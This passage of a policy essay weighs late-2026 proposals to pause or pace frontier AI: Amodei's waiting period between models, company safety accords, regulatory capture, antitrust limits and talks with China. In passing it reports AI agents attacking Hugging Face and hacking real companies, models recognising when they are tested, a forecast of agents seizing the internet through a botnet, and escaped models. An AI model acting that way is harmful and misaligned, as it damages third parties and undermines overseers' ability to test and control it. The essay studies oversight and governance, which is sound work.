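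Hubinger's estimate is higher than it may look beside the survey results, because it covers only ten years. Half the researchers who answered AI Impacts' question about losing control of AI gave a chance of at least 10%, but that question had no deadline. Whether Hubinger's number would trigger a pause depends on the limit. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, or 0.09% a month. That is about 100 times the British nuclear industry's limit, but less than a tenth of the 1% a month that AI Futures Project used as an example. The danger would probably be concentrated in the months when developers first built very powerful systems, so a monthly limit might trigger a pause only when it was nearly too late.

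The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly notes that such a figure is a personal judgement, not a measurement, and that many serious researchers give much lower ones. Hubinger's second statement may be more useful to someone deciding on a pause. An outsider can ask Anthropic to publish its plan for aligning superintelligence and judge whether it is convincing, but nobody can check a 10% chance that way.

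Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" after the summer's pauses, came closest to saying what should replace the companies' own judgement. Such pacing would set the trigger in advance and let outsiders check that companies had complied. Adler wanted it "across the frontier", so no company would have to stop alone. He also told Nolan that companies still lacked controls to prevent serious incidents and needed to use the extra time to build them. He has not published a threshold with these remarks.

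### How much insiders' testimony is worth

Employees' testimony is most valuable when they describe what they have seen, because they work with models months before the public does and know how much of the research AI is already doing. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Coxon said it was now "just a daily fact" of working with models that they recognise when they are being tested. Published results from OpenAI and Anthropic support both statements.

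Insiders have less of an advantage when they predict what a superintelligence would do, because none of them has seen one. Working on AI also gives them no special knowledge of whether China would honour a treaty. Marks is well placed to know what his superiors think, but he gave no survey to support his remark about senior staff.

The signers are also a small and self-selected group. About 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening. The others may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never received the request. Anthropic's share is high partly because the company has long presented itself as the most concerned with safety, which attracts employees who are already worried. Colleagues also hear the same arguments at work, so agreement among Hubinger, Marks and Benton is weaker evidence than agreement among three people at unconnected companies.

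Money could bias employees' testimony in two directions. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion and OpenAI at one that might exceed $1 trillion. Their employees' warnings could also serve as advertising. But a binding slowdown could make the shares worth much less, so an employee who calls for one is arguing against a large financial interest. The 267 anonymous signers also stood to gain little personal publicity.

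Coxon's case is the hardest to dismiss as marketing, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his post attacked that company too. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make him more likely to be right about extinction.

The size of his audience is no evidence either. His post had more than 115 million views within days. The resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February warning that "the world is in peril", had about a million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since Americans had turned against data centres in between. He also cites research on "availability cascades", in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

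The best reason to take the 2026 testimony more seriously than the 2024 letter is that outsiders could check more of it. For example, Marks mentioned models that had hacked into real companies, and anyone could read the companies' own reports. Employees will be most useful to a pause regime if they can report specific facts, such as an ignored alert or a weakened test, to someone with the power to act. The 2024 signers asked for protection for employees who make such reports, and the 2026 signers did not repeat the request.

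### "They could just stop"

Some critics saw the July statement as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which industry takes over regulation to serve private interests at the public's expense (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*). The policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous for the two leading labs to ask for global limits on the whole sector. Several signers shared part of this worry. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many pause proposals would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and that he had signed because a mechanism invented in a crisis would probably be a bad one.

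Whether the leading companies would benefit depends on the rule. A limit on only the most capable models would restrict the signers' employers first and give smaller rivals time to catch up. An expensive licence for every developer would protect the leaders from competition. The signers left both possibilities open, so it is too early to say that their proposal would favour the leading companies, but the possibility is a good reason not to let those companies write the details.

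According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores made nearly the opposite complaint, that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the reverse. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would have required outside audits. His complaint is more damaging than the suspicion of capture because audits are one of the tools that pacing would need. Pachocki suggested that auditors could enforce the standards he wanted. The lobbying does not show that OpenAI's researchers are insincere, but it does show that their signatures do not determine the company's position on legislation.

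Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signers ran these companies and "could just stop". Vie McCoy of OpenAI answered that the signers were asking the government for something laboratories could not do on their own. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

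McCoy is right about an international slowdown. A single lab cannot inspect another's data centres or negotiate with China. American companies that agreed to slow down together might also break antitrust law, a problem some signers raised.

Sinofsky's objection still has force against the most senior signers. OpenAI had already paused some training by the time the statement appeared, so short unilateral pauses were possible. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) argues that co-founders and chief scientists could at least have proposed a date, a coalition or a first draft of the criteria. They could also have promised to stop at a stated threshold if named rivals did the same, and none of these steps required government help. The hunger striker Michaël Trazzi had demanded such a promise from Demis Hassabis the year before.

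The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The signers had asked for an international effort for that reason, and Ball thought a US-China agreement would be enough to begin with. But the administration they were appealing to cited the same concern when it refused. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." If the government kept that position, the companies would have to begin designing the mechanisms themselves, as Schulman had suggested in July.

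## Proposals for shared limits, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, four days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave his reasons for slowing AI down without a pause. The second part, published on 30 November, outlined a law. The heads of several rival companies supported the general idea, but by early December Congress had passed no law on it, and most of the companies had promised little that would slow them down.

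### Amodei's plan

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

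That forecast is a personal judgement, but he avoids one weakness of using incidents as triggers, which is that the harm they do depends partly on luck. He takes the July attack seriously because of what the agents tried to do, even though it did little economic damage. He wants every frontier developer to respond as if its own models had carried it out.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which could happen in any order. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as its employees have. The evaluators check that the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from their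 governments. In the third, those governments try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states, while the United States keeps its export controls on chips.

Without the evaluators, nobody could check the rest. For example, Anthropic had removed the best evidence on whether it had doubled the pace of AI progress, so outsiders found that argument hard to judge. Evaluators working inside the company could see the evidence, but they would still need someone with the power to act on it. In his second essay, Amodei would give that power to the government.

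### A waiting period between models

The law Amodei outlines has five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI). The government would also be able to block dangerous models.

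The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Once a developer had a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, nobody would be allowed to use it to improve future frontier models for a set period, initially 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei wants to stop AI from building one successor after another without human involvement or understanding. He does not want to ban the routine jobs companies have long used AI for, such as writing code that filters data.

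Suppose a company has just finished Model A. Building its successor, Model B, would take 180 days with the help of the company's older model, but only 120 days with A's help. If staff must wait 60 days before using A, they can finish a third of the work with the older model in that time, then complete the rest with A in 80 days. B would take 140 days in total, 20 more than without the wait. A 90-day wait would delay B by 30 days.

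If A were good enough to cut the work to 60 days, the 60-day wait would delay B by 40 days instead of 20. The rule therefore causes little delay when a new model adds little to research, and more as research speeds up. Even if an AI could build its successor in a day, each new model would have to wait before helping, so AIs could build only about four to six successive generations a year. The wait would also give people more time to notice faults that grow from one model to the next. If each model took a month to build, seven successors would take seven months without the rule and 21 months with a 60-day wait before each one.

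Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time the rule would gain:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

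These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could release ten updates, each 5% better than the last, and end up with a model 63% better without any single update looking significant. To prevent this, a law would have to count all progress since the last model that had to wait.

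Checking compliance would also be difficult. The same model could be serving customers, helping safety researchers and writing code for its successor, and only the last use would break the rule. Embedded evaluators could check the company's internal records to see who was using the model and for what. But they would sometimes have to decide whether a new training method was safety research or capability research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better can count as both.

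The waiting period answers the three questions that Anthropic left open in June. The arrival of a much stronger model triggers it, it ends after 90 days, and an agency decides whether to extend it. Finke's criticism of fixed time limits applies here, because 90 days has no particular connection to how long it takes to find out if a model is safe. The agency's power to extend the wait partly addresses this, provided that the agency has good tests and is willing to use its power against a large company.

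### Pacing or pausing

Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are too great to give up, and developers can make it safe. He also argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully people build AI, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll, and that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small".

This last argument is a good reason to take care, but not a reason to prefer pacing to a pause, since a pause could also change the odds. His case against a pause therefore depends on China, what people would lose by waiting, and how long safety research needs. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models.

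The AI Futures Project disagrees mainly about how long this would take. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. In Gan's calculation, which used the group's judgements, 17 months of safety research with all of a company's computing power reduced the risk only to 1% a month.

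The group therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then try to negotiate an international slowdown, possibly along the lines of MIRI's draft treaty. If the talks failed because the Chinese government was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

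This plan is less absolute than the campaigns for a ban, because a failure to reach a deal would end the pause. That condition also makes it risky, because China could use the talks to catch up, and the United States might not know whether China was negotiating in good faith until most of the American lead had gone. If Lifland is right about how long safety research will take, the few months' delay in Amodei's plan would leave most of the danger in place.

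They also disagree about how to slow the companies. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies can spend on AI research. Lifland thinks disputes over blocking decisions are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is so weak, but he still wants the government to have the power to block models. A cap on computing power would avoid some of these disputes because officials can measure chips more easily than danger, but it would slow safe and dangerous research alike.

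### What the companies endorsed and what they promised

Amodei published his first essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September, and by that evening the heads of three rival companies had backed it. Berkowitz (2026) describes the sequence in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, had signed the 2023 open letter but had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown. An hour after the essay appeared, he wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

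None of these posts committed a company to anything, and the four men had not agreed on what "slow" meant. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay might ease pressure from investors, but it does not limit what OpenAI can train.

President Trump hosted the companies at the White House on 29 September, where they signed an accord on "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as taking part, and describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord was voluntary, though the White House was considering giving it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns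 day of accelerating ambition* (Zachary Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves. Audits could reveal that a company was taking too much risk, but a promise to hold audits would not by itself require the company to stop.

The companies made a second round of statements on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Jim VandeHei and Allen (2026) explain in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global agreement that people must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was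 "no path forward without regulation".

OpenAI's proposal differs from Amodei's in that better alignment would not be enough to lift the limit. Altman and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was also far beyond human understanding. People would therefore also have to become better at understanding and directing the AI, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. This condition is demanding and would require a measure of the gap between people and machines. Altman and Brockman also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so OpenAI's statement is not a call to stop.

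Anthropic has promised the most on its own. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and will try a 14-day waiting period. It also delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks and pushed back the release of new frontier models. Lifland calculates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continued, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He estimates that the 14-day wait would have a far larger effect if Anthropic kept it in place for as long as AI research was accelerating.

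According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that the most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. This belief comes closer to defining a trigger for a pause than most of what employees had said in July, because it concerns specific models they can use. However, the account is second-hand, and outsiders cannot examine the models.

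### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, made the main case against Amodei's proposed law. He called it "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of assessments and audits more easily than startups can. He added that the approach might suit a laboratory with a single family of models but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

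Sacks has a point about fixed costs, since an audit that cost $10 million would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter but could ruin a small company. How much this matters depends on which models the law covers. Amodei aims his requirements at frontier models, which few startups train. But startups do adapt existing models, so a careless definition could subject every customised version of a frontier model to the whole process. VandeHei and Allen note the opposite danger, that downloadable models with few safeguards could be risky even if they are small. A law could exempt small changes to a model that has already passed its tests, unless the changes removed safeguards or added a dangerous ability.

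Sacks had already challenged Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. Anthropic's later steps partly meet this challenge, since no law required them and some slowed its work. The challenge is also too harsh. A company can sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and still refuse to do much alone because its rivals would keep going, as the two-lab game shows.

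The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also suspicious of Amodei's position, but wanted more regulation rather than less. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. His criticism applies more to Anthropic's voluntary commitments than to the rest of Amodei's plan. Amodei's first essay already called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators. By November, he was arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

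In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but objects to the strategy behind it. Amodei describes Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top", in which a successful company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to copy them. Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the best current practices are still far from adequate, so spreading them does not justify accelerating everyone. He also points out that a company in second place can set a good example, which Amodei concedes.

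### Who could stop a model, and on what evidence

The main political proposals differ most in what would have to happen before the government could intervene:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period, November | A developer has a significantly more capable model | An agency sets the length | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if the agency extends the wait |
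| Amodei's blocking power, November | A model presents an unacceptable risk to the public | The government, through a defined administrative process | Safety and security improve to match the model's abilities |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, on evidence from the government | By implication, the risk is no longer imminent |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | The law takes effect | Congress, then a new federal agency | The agency is running and has set its rules; the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
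| AI Futures Project's pause, December | The existing evidence is enough | Governments, mainly those of the United States and China | High confidence that developers can build dangerous AI safely, or the failure of talks with China |

Anthropic circulated its bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The clearest reason for their view is the court test, which puts the burden of proof on the government. Evidence about a new model is often inconclusive, as it was in Anthropic's own biology trials, and under this test the company could carry on after an inconclusive result.

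The word "imminent" makes the test even harder to meet. A judge could accept every part of Amodei's botnet forecast and still find that a danger 6 to 12 months away was not imminent. By the time the danger was imminent, the model might already exist, and the government would have to prove its case while the model was in use. A court offers some protection against officials who want to punish a company for political reasons. Amodei's later proposal is meant to provide that protection through a defined administrative process instead, which would probably be faster.

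Amodei's November outline was stronger than the leaked bill in other respects too. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, whereas he now wants testing by government agencies or organisations that they license. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Amodei's outline said that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points.

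The revised bill text that Anthropic gives to Congress will be a better test of its position than an essay, because companies can support strong rules in public and weaker ones in private, as Alex Bores had complained. The difference between the bill and the second essay may also be innocent, since Anthropic could have drafted the bill before it adopted the essay's views.

Sanders and Casar would stop work first and have a new agency review models afterwards. The leaked bill would instead require the government to prove that a particular model was dangerous before work stopped.

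### Antitrust law

AI companies that agreed to slow down together without waiting for Congress could break American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. Courts condemn the plainest agreements of this kind without weighing their benefits. A safety motive may not protect the companies, because in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors cannot justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds would be making a similar argument.

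Anthropic's six-week delay raises no antitrust problem, because a company that slows down alone makes no agreement. A laboratory's public promise to stop training when named rivals do is less clear. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its main rival to collude, because the company had described on a public call with analysts the terms on which it would stop competing so hard on price. A regulator could see the laboratory's promise as a similar invitation. The aim would be very different, and the regulator might well decide not to object, but a cautious lawyer would want to know before the company made the announcement.

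The same uncertainty would apply to the mutually agreed pacing framework that a group of state lawmakers called for on 4 September, at least if companies negotiated it among themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

The safest solution is a law that imposes the same limit on every developer, because companies that obey it are not agreeing with one another to limit development. Companies can also lobby for such a law together. Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Without new legislation, companies could ask the Justice Department to review an agreement in advance and say whether it would sue, but its answer would not stop private lawsuits.

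The Defense Production Act, another possible route, lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. However, the Act exists mainly to increase the supply of things the country needs. To use it for a slowdown, the government would have to argue that national defence required less AI development.

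Agreements to share safety information or use common tests are easier to defend than agreements to stop. A shared test can still create a problem if every company promises to halt when it fails the test, because that promise restricts output. Companies could therefore start by sharing evaluators and incident reports, and let each company or the government decide whether to halt. Companies would still be under pressure to race, but lawmakers would have better information when deciding whether to require a slowdown.

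### China and the American lead

A law covering every American company would still not bind China. Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" and create a serious risk to national security.

The limit applies to the total delay, whether companies stop or only slow down. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries normally progress at the same speed. If American companies stop, China catches up in six months. If they go at half speed, China catches up in a year, but American progress has still been delayed by only six months.

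Lifland wrote in December 2026 that the US lead over China was nowhere near the many years he thinks are necessary. If the lead is still about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, the United States could keep it through the 60- to 90-day waiting period, which Lifland estimates would cause a delay of up to five months. But to get the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, the United States would have to increase its lead, slow China down or persuade it to join.

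Amodei relies partly on the second option. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and thinks the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. China might also progress more slowly if it had fewer new American models to learn from. But export controls take time to work, and it is uncertain how much they will slow Chinese developers, who have a strong reason to use their existing chips more efficiently.

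Export controls could also make an agreement harder to reach. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI always to remain under human control, but it also opposed what it described as technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. Amodei wants both cooperation on safety and continued export controls. China might accept this if it feared losing control of AI more than it resented the export controls, or it might demand chips in return for slowing down. An offer to relax the controls would be one of the strongest the United States could make in the talks, but relaxing them would help China catch up if the agreement failed.

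China's general support for human control does not show that it would accept a pause. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China shared the American companies' second thoughts. The White House did take steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, during a state visit to Washington. Each government could use the hotline to warn the other about an escaped model, but not to check what the other was training.

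For that, an agreement would need some kind of inspection, and a waiting period would be especially hard to inspect. If a country promised to stop a large training run, inspectors could look for unusual power use or count the chips in a data centre. If it promised only to keep a new model out of AI research for 90 days, the chips would be running whether or not it kept the promise. Inspectors would have to read the company's internal records, which would also reveal its methods and how close it was to its next advance. Neither country is likely to give a rival's inspectors the access that Anthropic gives its evaluators. An international limit might therefore have to be cruder than the domestic one, such as a cap on computing power, or rely on inspectors from countries that both sides trust.

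Burnham told the United Nations in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for one set of global standards on frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, to seek a deal in 2027.

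On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that governments must unite behind the principle that people always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Governments could probably agree to this without changing anything they do, unless it came with a test of whether people were still in control and a rule for what happened if a system failed. Such a test would be hard to pass on current evidence. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham's principle would amount to a pause if the G20 required such proof before developers went further, but it might change very little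 if the G20 instead required governments to prove that control had already failed.
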